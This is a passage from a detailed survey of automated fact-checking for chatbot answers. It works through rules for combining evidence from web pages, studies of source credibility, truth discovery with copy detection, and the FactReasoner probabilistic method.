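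The no-contradiction rule, which accepts a claim only if none of the k pages contradicts it, can reject true claims. If each page independently contradicts a true claim with probability q, the rule rejects the claim with probability 1 − (1 − q)^k. When q is 5%, the rule rejects a true claim 23% of the time with five pages and 40% of the time with ten.

A majority rule sides with whichever verdict more pages back. Assume that every page takes a side and picks the wrong one with probability q. Five pages then give the wrong verdict only if at least three are wrong, which happens with probability

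10q³(1 − q)² + 5q⁴(1 − q) + q⁵.

For q = 0.05 this is about 0.12%, whether the claim is true or false. The table compares the rules under this assumption and counts a five-to-five tie as an error.

| Rule | False claim accepted, 5 pages | False claim accepted, 10 pages | True claim rejected, 5 pages | True claim rejected, 10 pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any-support | 23% | 40% | almost never | almost never |
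| No-contradiction | almost never | almost never | 23% | 40% |
| Majority | 0.1% | under 0.01% | 0.1% | under 0.01% |

The majority rule gets more accurate with extra pages, while each of the other rules gets worse at one kind of claim. The majority rule's advantage shrinks when few pages support or contradict the claim. With three such pages, the any-support rule accepts a false claim 14% of the time, and the majority rule errs 0.7% of the time. With one page, all three rules give the same verdict and err 5% of the time. The any-support rule is easiest to justify for obscure claims, but a majority of the pages that address the claim would work just as well. Only a rule requiring a majority of all retrieved pages, including those that don't address the claim, would reject these claims.

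For claims such as dates, the two rules aren't exact mirror images. A page contradicts the true date of April 4 if it gives any other date, but it supports the false date of May 30 only if it gives May 30. Suppose 5% of pages have the wrong date and their errors are spread evenly over ten dates. Then q is 0.5% for any particular false date, and with five pages the any-support rule accepts that date about 2.5% of the time. The no-contradiction rule still rejects the true date 23% of the time. This helps the any-support rule, but real errors aren't spread so evenly. May 30 was the date of the season finale, so several writers could confuse it with the premiere, and a chatbot that learned from their pages might well repeat that date.

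The weakest assumption in this calculation is that the pages are independent. If five pages copied the date from the same article, they count as one page, and every rule errs 5% of the time. Copying therefore removes the majority rule's advantage and makes the any-support rule safer than the formula predicts.

The checker can also produce false support, so q includes its errors as well as those of web pages. In the FActScore tests, the judging model accepted the claim that Samuel Oboh is Nigerian even when given retrieved passages, although Wikipedia describes him as a Canadian architect. Min and colleagues attribute this to an association between names and nationalities. When they used a small open model as the judge, it estimated that 75% of the claims in ChatGPT's biographies had support, compared with 58% according to human raters.

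They then accepted a claim only if a second method also supported it. This method hides each word of the claim in turn and measures how well another model can fill it in from the source. With both methods, the estimate for ChatGPT fell to 59%, very close to the human figure. But for PerplexityAI, a chatbot with web search whose answers contained more supported claims, the estimate fell from 72% to 62%, while the human figure was 71.5%. Requiring agreement removed false support for ChatGPT's claims but also rejected true claims from PerplexityAI. The formulas predict this trade-off, though here the agreement was between methods, not pages.

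Some evidence suggests that checkers accept more claims when the search is wider. Marinescu and colleagues tested several checkers on 157 biographies written by ChatGPT, with about 31 claims each. Human raters found support in Wikipedia for an average of 20 claims per biography. With up to three Wikipedia results per claim and Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, the FActScore prompt accepted 19 claims per biography, FactVerify 15 and VeriScore 12. With up to five Google results per claim, each accepted 23.

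Marinescu and colleagues write that the error rose for all the checkers, and blame noisier pages that produce false support. In their figures, it rose only for two versions of their own system. For the three older prompts, the average gap between a checker's precision and the human figure shrank, from 0.27 to 0.13 for VeriScore. The human labels come from Wikipedia alone, so some of the additional claims may be true but missing from it, as Hibo Wardere's memoir was. The number of pages and the source changed together, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a larger k from that of better coverage or a higher q.

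*FactAlign* (2024) made the opposite change. It followed SAFE's procedure but replaced Google with Wikipedia to save money, and found very little effect on the outcome. Its counts per answer had a correlation with SAFE's of 0.93 for supported claims and 0.82 for unsupported ones. These correlations show that the two checkers tended to give high and low counts to the same answers, but the correlations would stay high even if one checker accepted three more claims in every answer. The result is therefore compatible with the increase that Marinescu and colleagues observed.

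### Searching in the claim's own words

The formulas treat the retrieved pages as a fair sample of what the web has on the subject. But the checker's search query determines which pages are retrieved, and in many systems the query is the claim itself. Song and colleagues search this way, and so does *Only Say What You Know*, which describes the step as retrieving "supporting evidence". Marinescu and colleagues also used claims as queries in their experiments, although they acknowledge that a language model could write better ones.

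Search engines favour pages that match the words of the query. A search for "Season 5 of Prison Break came out on May 30, 2017" is likely to return pages that contain that date, and a page that gives only the April premiere may drop out of the first ten results. A search for "When did season 5 of Prison Break come out?" doesn't favour either date. The other page from the Google study also contains the date in the claim, because it lists both the April premiere and the May 30 finale. If its snippet showed only the finale, a hasty checker could count it as a second page supporting the claim, even though the full page refutes it.

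Searching for a claim in its own words raises q for that claim. It also makes contradicting pages harder to find, which weakens the no-contradiction and majority rules too, because no way of combining the results can recover a page the search didn't return.

Two cases from the study by Song and colleagues seem to show this effect. One of the three raters accepted a page about a different man, the Venezuelan writer and literary critic Guillermo Sucre, as support for the claim that Luis Guillermo Rivera has written literary criticism. For the claim that Jessica Barboza was born in São Paulo, the results included a Wikipedia article about a Jessica Barboza from Maracaibo in Venezuela and a Facebook page for someone of that name from São Paulo. The three raters gave three different verdicts. The any-support rule could accept the claim because of the Facebook page, though nobody could tell whether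 it was about the right woman. In both cases, the search seems to have found pages that matched the words of the claim but not necessarily the person.

In the same study, supported claims far outnumbered contradicted ones. Searching in the claims' own words would skew the results that way, but so would a sample of mostly true claims, and the study has no comparison with neutral queries. The small WebGPT experiment compared sceptical, neutral and affirming questions, but it varied the user's question rather than a checker's search query. A direct test would search for each claim twice, once in its own words and once as a neutral question, and count how many verdicts changed.

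A checker can also miss support for a true claim when the source words it differently. One claim was that railways can place additional locomotives along a long train to spread the pulling force. A search returned a page about doing this with "DPUs" (distributed power units), which are locomotives, but the checker marked the claim as unsupported because the page used a different term. Song and colleagues found that the claims their checker accepted tended to resemble encyclopedia text and to match the search results in wording or meaning.

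Turning the claim into a neutral question would remove the bias, but it creates other problems. Min and colleagues tried something similar at the judging stage. A model wrote a question from the claim, answered it without seeing the expected answer, and then compared the two answers. Its F1 score, which measures agreement with human labels on a scale up to 100, was 13 to 22 points lower than when the model was asked "True or False?" The questions were often too vague. For example, the model turned the correct claim that Samuel Oboh is an architect into "What is Samuel Oboh's job?" It answered "Vice President", which was also correct but didn't match "architect", so the checker marked the claim as unsupported.

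## Letting the more reliable source decide

Rules that only count pages ignore who published them. Suppose a checker looks up the claim that the footballer Paul Pogba quit the French national team in response to President Macron's comments on Islamist terrorism. A search returns an article from Mehr, an Iranian news agency, that supports the claim and one from the BBC that contradicts it. *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (Ge, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to show why source credibility matters. The any-support rule accepts the claim, the no-contradiction rule rejects it, and a majority vote ends in a tie. Most readers would believe the BBC. Some people think a checker should do the same and let the more credible source decide the verdict when sources conflict.

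Some professionals already work partly this way. Schlichtkrull (2024) writes in *Generating Media Background Checks for Automated Source Critical Reasoning* that good practice for journalists and historians is to use several sources, show how reliable each is and which way it leans, and explain to readers why the sources disagree. Members of the International Fact-Checking Network must disclose a source's interests if readers might reasonably think those interests affect its accuracy. These practices go further than letting the more reliable source decide, because readers learn why the expert trusted one source over another and can object.

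### What Google tells its search raters

The people who rate Google's search results work from a public manual of more than 180 pages, Google's *General Guidelines* (2025). Google uses their ratings to test changes to its search engine, and a rating doesn't directly affect where a page appears. Search Engine Land's *Google updates search quality raters guidelines adding AI Overview examples* reports that Google called the September 2025 edition a minor update. That edition was still current in April 2026, according to *Google Quality Rater Guidelines in 2026* (2026), a post on the search-marketing blog TheGuideX.

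Google's raters grade pages from Lowest to Highest, and a page they don't trust can't get a good grade. Google defines trust as how far a page is "accurate, honest, safe, and reliable". Three other qualities help raters judge it. Experience is first-hand acquaintance with the subject, such as having used the product under review. Expertise is the knowledge or skill the topic requires, so advice on rewiring a house deserves more trust from an electrician than from someone who likes old houses. Authoritativeness is a reputation as the place to go for something, as the government's passport page is for renewing a passport. None of these makes up for a lack of trust, since a financial scam is untrustworthy however skilled the scammer. The 2019 edition of the rater guidelines had no separate category for experience. A later revision added it and put trust at the centre, according to Search Engine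 Land's *E-E-A-T and major updates to Google’s quality rater guidelines*.

Raters judge a site's reputation by searching for what independent people have written about it, ignoring the site's own pages and traffic figures. If they can't find a reputation for a small site, they don't count this for or against it. If a site's description of itself conflicts with reputable independent sources, raters should trust the independent sources.

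Expert consensus matters most on topics that could damage someone's health, finances or safety, or the welfare of society. Google calls these "Your Money or Your Life" topics. Pages about them must be accurate and consistent with "well-established expert consensus", and health advice that contradicts the consensus and could cause serious harm gets the Lowest grade. Google asks much less of pages on harmless subjects such as music awards. Google's manual for raters doesn't include expert consensus in its opening list of definitions, so raters have to recognise it themselves. That is easy for smoking and cancer, but harder for fasting and diabetes, where one medical page may recommend what another advises against.

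These instructions only partly support the credibility view. Raters grade one page at a time and don't choose between two pages that contradict each other on a fact. Trust also includes accuracy, so raters have to examine a page's claims before grading it, whereas credibility is supposed to be settled before the claims are examined. Reputation is closer to credibility in that sense. Google also warns raters that harmful pages can look official or expert, and asks them to check government and university pages for harm like any others.

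### Turning reputation into data

An automated checker needs these judgments in a form it can use. Many researchers get them from Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC), a volunteer-run website that publishes ratings and detailed reports on almost 7,000 media organisations. A program can easily sort sources by the ratings, and the reports give the reasons behind them, such as who owns an outlet, who funds it, and which of its stories have failed fact-checks.

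In early tests, a popular chatbot with web search relied on Syrian state news and denied that the Syrian government had used chemical weapons. A short description of the outlet might have prevented this. Schlichtkrull collected 6,709 reports from Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC), removed the ratings, and tested whether language models could write similar "media background checks" when given only a source's name. In one version, the program ran seven standard searches about the outlet, extracted answers from the results, and added them to the check one by one. It could not use MBFC or sites that linked to it.

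To score a check, Schlichtkrull split the MBFC report into single facts, much as Min and colleagues had done with biographies, and counted how many the generated check also contained. GPT-3.5 recovered 22.7% of the facts from memory and 26.1% with search, while Llama 3 8B, a small open model, recovered 24.4% and 25.1%. The scoring was imperfect, since an MBFC report compared with itself scored only 84%, but the generated checks were still far from complete. Schlichtkrull writes that search greatly improves performance, which seems too strong for gains of 3.4 and 0.7 percentage points. In a small sample, the checks most often omitted names, such as the editor's.

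Even these incomplete background checks made it easier for people to decide which source to trust. Schlichtkrull put together 20 questions, ten about controversial subjects and ten rephrased from claims that fact-checkers had refuted. For each question, he took two disagreeing pages from the first page of Google results. Eleven researchers in language technology answered ten questions each, some with a background check and some without. On a scale from 1 (very easy) to 5 (very difficult), they rated the difficulty of deciding which source to trust at 1.95 with a check and 2.88 without. They also found the questions easier to answer with a check, but that difference was not statistically significant.

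In a second test, GPT-4 answered a question from one of the two pages, with or without a check on the page's publisher. The same researchers preferred the answer written with a check in 165 of 220 comparisons and the other answer in 26. They also rated the answers written with checks as less misleading, at 1.57 against 2.58 on a five-point scale. This is good evidence that the checks make a model more careful with a bad source. But GPT-4 saw only one page at a time, so it never had to choose between conflicting pages, and the researchers gave their impressions of the answers without judging whether the answers were true.

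A test can also build in source credibility by taking its correct answers from trusted sources. Bashlovkina, Kuang and colleagues (2023), in *Trusted Source Alignment in Large Language Models*, define trusted source alignment as a model's tendency to agree with trusted publishers when the facts are uncertain or controversial. They measured it with FactCheckQA, a dataset they built from fact-checking articles. It has 20,871 claims, which fact-checkers had judged true, false or something else. Agreement with the fact-checkers rose with model size, from little better than guessing for the smallest versions of PaLM 2, a Google model of that time, to as much as 80% balanced accuracy for the largest. A model that repeats a fact-checker's mistake gets credit for it, so the score measures truth only as far as the fact-checkers are right.

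### Does credibility help a checker when pages conflict?

Ge and colleagues tested the view more directly with CONFACT, a set of claims for which a search returns evidence on both sides. They took 3,180 claims that fact-checkers had found true or false, mostly from FactCheckQA, and left out claims from social media because search engines find those less easily. GPT-4 turned each claim into a yes-or-no question, such as "Did Nigeria have a population of 45 million at the time of independence?", and the researchers saved the first ten Google results for each question. The example question still contains the figure from the claim, so the search probably has the bias that comes from using a claim's own words.

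GPT-4 then judged three times whether each page supported or refuted the claim, from the web address alone, from the text, and from the text with reasons. By majority vote, it found pages on both sides for 611 claims, about 19% of the total. A web address often doesn't show what a page says, and people who then read the pages confirmed a conflict for only 287 of the claims. Their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.586, which Ge and colleagues call strong but which is below the 0.667 that many researchers treat as the minimum.

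The basic checker splits the pages into passages of up to 256 words, picks the five most relevant, and has a language model answer yes or no. Ge and colleagues changed it to take source credibility into account at three points.

They could filter out pages from sources with low credibility before choosing passages. Or they could keep all the pages and change the ranking, so that a passage's score became

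score = relevance + 0.8 × credibility,

where credibility is a number between 0 and 1 that another model predicts from a description of the source. The other option was to leave the selection of passages alone and show the model a description of the publisher beside each one. In one version of this, the model gave a verdict with reasons for each passage and then a final verdict from all of these.

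The table gives the accuracy of three small open models on the 611 claims, with source information from MBFC only.

| How the checker used credibility | Llama 3.1 | Qwen 2 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 71.4% | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| Removed weak sources | 71.5% | 78.4% | 77.7% |
| Added credibility to the ranking score | 67.8% | 75.6% | 75.1% |
| Showed a description beside each passage | 73.2% | 79.2% | 79.9% |
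| Showed descriptions, judged each passage, then combined | 76.8% | 67.9% | 66.6% |

Putting descriptions beside the passages raised every model's accuracy by 0.8 to 2.3 points, or 5 to 14 more correct answers on 611 claims. On the 287 claims with a confirmed conflict, the gain was 0.7 to 2.8 points. Filtering made almost no difference, and adding credibility to the ranking lowered accuracy for all three models. Ge and colleagues think this is because a highly credible source may not have the passage relevant to the claim. They also warn that removing unreliable pages can take away the misleading version of a story, which a model needs in order to recognise it.

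Accuracy is a poor guide here, because the right answer to 486 of the 611 questions is "no". A program that always answered "no" would score 79.5%, better than most entries in the table. A majority vote over the five passages also scored about 80%, apparently by answering "no" nearly every time. Ge and colleagues therefore also report macro-F1, which gives equal weight to the "yes" and "no" questions. Always answering "no" would score about 44 on this measure. Mistral scored 70.8 without source information and 73.1 with descriptions, so it did much better than that, and the descriptions helped a little. Ge and colleagues write that Llama improved by 10 points on macro-F1, but in their results the largest gain with an otherwise identical prompt is about 3.

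MBFC covers only some outlets, so Ge and colleagues also had a model research the missing ones. Showing these generated descriptions alongside MBFC's raised accuracy by up to 3.6 points over giving no source information, but filtering sources by them lowered Llama's accuracy by 4 points. The program that sorts sources into high, medium and low credibility matched existing ratings about 70% of the time. In one error, the question was whether Britain's deficit had come down under the Conservatives. Fact-checkers said it had, but the model relied on a Tax Research UK page that pointed the other way, because the generated description had wrongly rated that site highly reliable.

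People did no better with the added information. Four researchers judged 20 of the claims and were right about 49% of the time without source information, 50% with MBFC's and 48% with generated descriptions added. They often answered "unsure". With so few people and claims, differences of a point or two are not meaningful. Overall, the experiments suggest that credibility information helps a little when the model can read it, and may do harm when a program uses it to discard or reorder evidence. Larger models might use the descriptions better, though GPT-4o had no clear advantage over the small models in the tests without descriptions.

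### Which sources models already favour

Checkers that get no descriptions of sources still see publishers' names. Song and colleagues told their checker to consider whether a link is trustworthy, which leaves the decision to whatever the model has learned about sources. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) measured these learned tendencies in 13 open models.

They wanted to separate the effect of a source from what a model already knows, so they invented everything. The model saw two tables about a fictional person, place or product, identical except for one detail such as a nationality. It then had to choose between the two versions. The researchers recorded the probability it gave to the version in table A, first without any sources and then with each table credited to an invented newspaper, government agency, private person or social media account. The source preference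 is the change,

SP = P(A with sources) − P(A without sources).

If the model gave A a probability of 50% at first and 60% once A came from a government agency and B from a social media account, its preference for the agency would be 10 percentage points. The researchers averaged this preference over 7,440 pairs of tables. They showed each pair in both orders because models often favour an answer for its position.

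All 13 models favoured a table with a source over one without. When both had sources, 11 of the models favoured government agencies and newspapers over private persons and social media accounts. Overall, government agencies ranked first and newspapers second. Models also gave more weight to newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers. The order held when the researchers added the option "Can't be answered". Nine of the models gave that option an average probability of about 12% or less, but a careful judge would have chosen it more often, because nothing in the tables could show which version was right.

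Schuster and colleagues then tested whether repetition could make models prefer a weaker source. When they set one government table against two identical tables from different social media accounts, all the models switched to the social media version. A second source could be a reasonable basis for switching, but the models kept to the government version when a single table named both accounts in its heading. They chose the social media version again when one account's table appeared twice, although the second copy added no evidence. On average, repeating one account's table moved the preference by about 30 points, while naming two accounts over one table moved it by about 6. The models responded mainly to repeated text rather than to the number of sources.

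People have a similar weakness, since repeating a statement just once can make it seem more accurate to them. This can mislead a checker when five retrieved passages include several copies of the same story. Ge and colleagues saw a similar effect with real pages, where their model often followed three sources of low credibility over one authoritative source that contradicted them.

Telling the models to assess sources and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original order. Training worked better. Schuster and colleagues trained a copy of Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, to give the same answers to repeated tables as the original gave without repetition. When the government table faced a repeated table with no source, this training, combined with an instruction to consider credibility, cut the effect of repetition from 45.9 points to 9.6. The model kept 72.5% of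 its original preference for the government table. In an artificial test like this, a program could delete the duplicates. Copies are harder to spot on real pages, where the wording varies, and the researchers don't know whether their method would work there.

A model's stated opinion of a source also does not always match how it uses that source. The researchers asked the models which of two sources was more credible and compared the replies with the models' earlier choices between tables. In 139 of 195 comparisons, the reply favored the same source, usually more strongly. In 38, it favored the other source.

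Models' default ranking of sources is not evidence that the ranking is right. Schuster and colleagues think trust in institutions is generally good, but that no ranking of sources is correct in every context. Interest groups can capture institutions, and people with little power may know more about how they are treated than official accounts record.

### Whether raters agree about credibility

Letting the more credible source decide works only if people can agree on which source that is. Fernández-Pichel, Meyer and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Reliability of Health Information Credibility Assessments*, tested this with guidelines from TREC, a series of search evaluations. In TREC's work on health misinformation, judges label web pages as high, medium or low in credibility. High means the page is "unquestionably trustworthy and authoritative", and low means there is little reason to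 believe it.

Four of the researchers independently labelled 12 health pages using these guidelines. Agreement between pairs, corrected for chance so that 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.25 to 0.79, with a median of 0.44. Krippendorff's alpha for all four was 0.6. The annotators who judged attribution for Rashkin and colleagues reached 0.69 to 0.79. Twelve pages is a small sample, and the tasks differed, but the comparison fits the argument that support is easier to judge than reliability.

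When the four raters discussed their labels, they found that the guidelines were long and unnumbered, with no clear boundaries between levels. The guidelines also relied on words such as trustworthiness, authoritativeness and expertise, which each rater understood differently. Google's manual uses the same words, with more explanation and many examples, but none of these studies measured how well Google's raters agree.

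Fernández-Pichel and colleagues replaced the guidelines with six short rules in a flowchart. A page that is a scientific paper, or comes from a medical publisher, a hospital, a government or a university, gets the top score at once. A page that exists to sell something gets zero. A page gets the middle score if its author is qualified or if it cites medical sources. Unsupported advice from a non-expert also gets zero, as do claims that contradict medical consensus. With these rules, alpha for the same four people rose to 0.88, and it was 0.93 on 12 new pages.

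They had written the rules themselves, so they also recruited four colleagues who had not been involved. With all eight people, alpha was 0.72. Agreement between some pairs was as low as 0.18, mostly because one colleague read the rules differently. For example, people disagreed about whether a dentist's website that invited visitors to book an appointment was a clinic or an advertisement. Without that colleague, agreement was about 0.8. So clear rules can make people agree on credibility.

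But raters can agree and still be wrong. Fernández-Pichel and colleagues acknowledge that they don't yet know how well their rules track a page's real credibility. The order of the steps is one reason for doubt, because a hospital page gets the top score in the first step and the test for claims against medical consensus comes in the last. If a hospital published a false claim, everyone following the flowchart would give the page the top score. The consensus rule decided none of the researchers' own labels, perhaps because few pages got that far. Part of the gain in agreement probably comes from asking raters who published a page, which is easy to see, instead of whether to believe it.

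### Topic, time and the people who do the rating

A source may be more reliable on some topics than on others, which a single score per source does not show. Google tells raters to research a site's reputation for the topic of the page, because a site may be a favourite for funny videos and a bad source of financial information. Even within one topic, credibility depends on the claim. According to the manual, patients are a good source on what it is like to cope with treatment for liver cancer, while information about treatment options and life expectancy should come from experts. Schlichtkrull found that MBFC reports sometimes include similar warnings, such as that an outlet is unreliable on healthcare or on a particular advertiser. A written description of a source can keep these warnings, which are lost in a single score.

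Ranking sources by type can fail in the same way. Most of the 13 models rank newspapers above individuals, but Schuster and colleagues cite a 1951 experiment in which American participants found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*.

Sources also change. An outlet can get a new owner or lose its specialist reporters, so an older rating may no longer be accurate. Ge and colleagues concede that they treated credibility as fixed across topics and periods. A reliable source can also have an outdated page. If an official site still lists 35 countries that recognise same-sex marriage and a new blog post lists 38, following the rule gives the older figure. Even the most respected sources can be wrong about current facts, and a publisher's rating won't help readers spot these errors in time.

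Reliability ratings also depend on who makes them. Ge and colleagues describe MBFC's ratings as expert annotations, although volunteers run the site, and acknowledge that their checker inherits any bias the site has. Their own non-expert annotators rated about 95% of mainstream news sources as neutral or better, whereas Ge and colleagues report that journalism experts had found about 30% of them not credible. These two groups would settle many conflicts differently, and it isn't obvious that either is right. Google's raters have to reflect the cultural standards of the place they rate for, so two raters in different countries could follow the manual faithfully and reach different conclusions about the same newspaper.

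Schlichtkrull points out that background checks rely on sources too. A reader could ask for a check on those sources, then a check on that check, and so on without end. Background checks can establish trust only for someone who already trusts something. The ratings are also somewhat circular. A main reason for rating an outlet unreliable is that it has failed fact-checks, which depended on somebody deciding which claims were true. If the fact-checkers had simply followed the more credible outlets, the ratings would confirm themselves.

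### Is a rough rating better than none?

Despite these objections, a checker can't avoid judging credibility. Treating the BBC and Mehr as equals is also a rating, and assuming that all publishers are equally reliable is surely worse than using MBFC's ratings. Even ratings with many errors can help. If two pages disagree about a yes-or-no claim, choosing one at random gives the right answer half the time, so choosing the higher-rated page is better if that page is correct more than half the time.

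The experiments mostly support this, though the benefit was small. Schlichtkrull's background checks contained only about a quarter of the facts in the MBFC reports, yet they made answers seem less misleading. Descriptions also raised the accuracy of all three models Ge and colleagues tested, even with generated descriptions added.

However, the argument assumes that the ratings beat chance for the kind of claim in question, which overall performance can't guarantee. On a fast-changing subject, the best-rated sources could be slower to update than others and so more often wrong. The argument also compares ratings only with a coin toss. If one highly rated page contradicts several independent pages with middling ratings, the majority could be the better guide, but a rule that always follows the best source ignores that evidence. A rough rating is more useful if other evidence can outweigh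 it, for instance when a checker treats credibility as a starting probability.

For many ordinary claims, the sources' credibility ratings will also be too similar to settle a conflict. If the two *Prison Break* pages come from entertainment sites of about the same standing, a checker would have to choose between April 4 and May 30 based on what the pages contain.

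## Weighing all the evidence for and against

A checker can count every page for or against a claim, give better pages more weight, and accept the claim if the weighted evidence favours it. The difficulty is deciding how much weight each page should get. Researchers have tried estimating the weights from disagreements between the sources, deriving them from probabilities, and letting a language model decide.

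### Estimating truth and reliability together

Database researchers faced conflicting sources years before chatbots, when they merged lists from many websites or company files. Dong and Naumann (2009), in *Data Fusion*, trace such conflicts to typing errors, transmission errors, wrong calculations and variant spellings. A program has to recognise that "Kantstr." and "Kantstrasse" are the same street before it can count how many sources agree.

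Truth discovery is the name for methods that estimate which values are true and which sources are reliable at the same time. In 2009, Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, developed a version that also looks for sources that copy from each other. The two estimates depend on each other, because a source is reliable if its claims are probable, and a claim is probable if reliable sources make it. The usual way into this circle is to guess and then improve the guess:

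1. Give every source the same accuracy, for example 80%.
2. Work out the probability of each value from the sources that give it, counting accurate sources more heavily.
3. Reset each source's accuracy to the average probability of the values it gives.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

Step 2 needs a weight for each source. Assume that a question has one true answer and n false ones, and that a source with accuracy A is equally likely to choose any of the false ones when it is wrong. The source then gives the true answer with probability A and any particular false answer with probability (1 − A)/n. The weight is the logarithm of the ratio between the two,

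w = ln( nA / (1 − A) ).

The program adds up the weights of the sources behind each value, and the value's probability is proportional to e raised to that total. With ten possible false answers, a source that is right 90% of the time has a weight of 4.5. One that is right half the time still has a weight of 2.3, because two such sources would rarely make the same mistake. A source that picks at random among all eleven answers has a weight of zero.

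For a yes-or-no claim, n is 1, and a source that is right half the time has no weight. A source with 90% accuracy has a weight of 2.20, and one with 60% accuracy has a weight of 0.41. One 90% source therefore outweighs five 60% sources that contradict it, but not six. Adding the six weights is valid only if those sources reached their answers independently.

### Three copies against two independent pages

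False stories often reach many sites because sites copy one another. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, by Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, mentions the premature obituary of Steve Jobs and the supposed second bankruptcy of United Airlines.

Suppose a search about season 5 of *Prison Break* finds five pages, each from a site that is 80% accurate. Two independent pages correctly give April 4 as the premiere. Three give May 30, but two of those copied the third. With ten possible false dates, each page has a weight of ln 40, or 3.69. The weights add up to 7.38 for April 4 and 11.07 for May 30, so the odds favor the wrong date by 40 to 1.

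To correct for this, Dong and colleagues reduce each source's weight by the chance that it copied its value. The program takes the sources in turn and multiplies the weight of each by

1 − c × P(this source copies that one)

for every source it has already counted, where c is the share of its values that a copier takes from the other source. If c is 0.8 and the copying is certain, the first May 30 page keeps its full weight, the second keeps 0.2 of it, and the third keeps 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04.

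| | Weight for April 4 | Weight for May 30 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every page counts in full | 7.38 | 11.07 | May 30, by 40 to 1 |
| Copies count for less | 7.38 | 1.24 × 3.69 = 4.57 | April 4, by more than 16 to 1 |

The program can detect copying from shared mistakes, because independent sites rarely make the same one. Agreement on a correct date reveals little, since there is only one correct date to agree on. With an accuracy of 80% and ten possible false dates, two independent sites would give the same wrong date for 0.4% of programmes, while a site and its copier would do so for about 16%. One shared error therefore multiplies the odds of copying by about 40, whereas a shared correct date multiplies them by only 1.2 and a disagreement divides them by 5.

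This calculation requires knowing which dates are wrong, so the program revises its estimates of truth, accuracy and copying together in repeated rounds. It needs many claims from the same sites. If it has only the premiere date from each of the five pages, the first round will favour May 30, and the three copies will look like three sites that got the date right. The program can detect the copying only if the sites also share errors about other programmes, and those errors can be identified by comparison with independent sites.

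A company merging databases has that kind of record, but a checker with five or ten search results for one claim usually doesn't. The checker could keep a history of each site's answers across thousands of claims, or look for copied wording and earlier publication dates, but none of the newer systems described below does either.

### How FactReasoner computes a probability

FactReasoner, built by Marinescu and colleagues, weighs the evidence for one answer at a time without using any history of the sources. Like other checkers, it splits the answer into claims and retrieves pages for them. Other checkers then put a claim and its pages in one prompt and ask a language model for a verdict. FactReasoner instead has the model read one page and one claim at a time, and a separate program combines the results.

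The program treats each claim and each page as a variable that is either true or false. Each variable gets a prior, its probability before the program considers how claims and pages relate. Claims start at 0.5, which favors neither true nor false. Pages start at a high value such as 0.99 because Marinescu and colleagues assume the knowledge source is reliable, but they note that a less reliable source could have a lower prior.

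The model labels each pair by whether the page entails the claim, contradicts it, or does neither. Entailment is roughly what raters call support. The program drops the pairs labelled "neither" and turns each of the others into a factor, a small table of numbers that makes some combinations of true and false more likely than others. In the table below, p is the probability that the model assigned to the label it chose.

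| Page | Claim | Factor if the page entails the claim | Factor if the page contradicts the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | p | 1 − p |
| true | false | 1 − p | p |
| false | true | p | p |
| false | false | p | p |

The last two rows are the same whether the claim is true or false, so a false page is not evidence for or against the claim. The probability of any complete combination is proportional to the product of all its priors and factors. To get the probability of one claim, the program adds up these products for the combinations in which the claim is true and divides by the total for all combinations. Long answers have too many combinations to list, so FactReasoner uses an approximation.

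Marinescu and colleagues give an example with one claim and two pages, which is small enough to check by hand. The first page entails the claim with p = 0.8, the second contradicts it with p = 0.9, and both pages have a prior of 0.99. If the claim is true, the supporting page contributes

0.99 × 0.8 + 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.8

and the contradicting page contributes

0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.108,

which multiply to 0.0864. If the claim is false, the supporting page contributes 0.99 × 0.2 + 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.206 and the contradicting page contributes 0.9, which multiply to 0.1854. The claim's own prior of 0.5 cancels out, so its probability is

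0.0864 / (0.0864 + 0.1854) = 0.32.

FactReasoner counts a claim as supported if it is more likely true than false, so this one fails. Now suppose that the contradicting page comes from an unreliable site and has a prior of 0.5. If the claim is true, that page contributes 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.5 instead of 0.108. If it is false, the page still contributes 0.9. The probability becomes

0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1854) = 0.68,

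and the claim passes, although neither page has changed. Additional support also helps. With the original priors, a second page that entails the claim at 0.8 would raise its probability from 0.32 to 0.64. This is an advantage over a rule that rejects a claim after one contradiction, because a single misread page no longer decides the verdict.

Pages can also affect each other. In an extended version of the example, a third page contradicts the second but is unrelated to the claim, and the claim's score rises from 0.32 to 0.59. The increase depends heavily on the strength of the contradiction. In the same calculation, a strength of 0.99 gives the claim a score of 0.61, but a strength of 0.9 gives only 0.41, and the claim still fails.

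This happens because the prior of 0.99 allows a 1% chance that a page is wrong, while a reading at 0.9 allows a 10% chance that the model misread the pair. When two trusted pages contradict each other, the program therefore treats a misreading as more likely than an error in the pages. With no other evidence, two pages with priors of 0.99 and a contradiction of 0.9 between them each remain about 92% likely to be true. This may be reasonable for Wikipedia articles and a model that often misreads, but it suits two websites that give different premiere dates poorly.

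FactReasoner also doesn't correct for copying beyond removing duplicate pages, so a reworded copy counts as further evidence. If the three May 30 pages each entail the wrong date at 0.9 and the two April pages each contradict it at 0.9, the wrong date gets a probability of 0.89. One version of the program links pages that entail each other, using a factor that favours both being true or both being false, so agreeing pages strengthen each other. In the example with two supporting pages, linking them at 0.9 raises the claim's probability from 0.64 to 0.66, whereas Dong and colleagues' method would lower it if one page had copied the other.

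### FactReasoner against checkers that use a prompt

Marinescu and colleagues compared FactReasoner with three prompt-based checkers on the 157 ChatGPT biographies that human raters had checked against Wikipedia. Every checker used the same claims and retrieved pages, with Llama 3.1 70B as the judging model for the results in the table. The table shows F1 (agreement with the human labels) and the average gap between a checker's factual precision and the human figure, on a scale from 0 to 1.

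| Checker | F1, Wikipedia pages | F1, Google results | Gap, Wikipedia pages | Gap, Google results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore prompt | 73 | 82 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| FactVerify | 73 | 82 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| VeriScore | 64 | 81 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| FactReasoner, each claim with its own pages | 71 | 81 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
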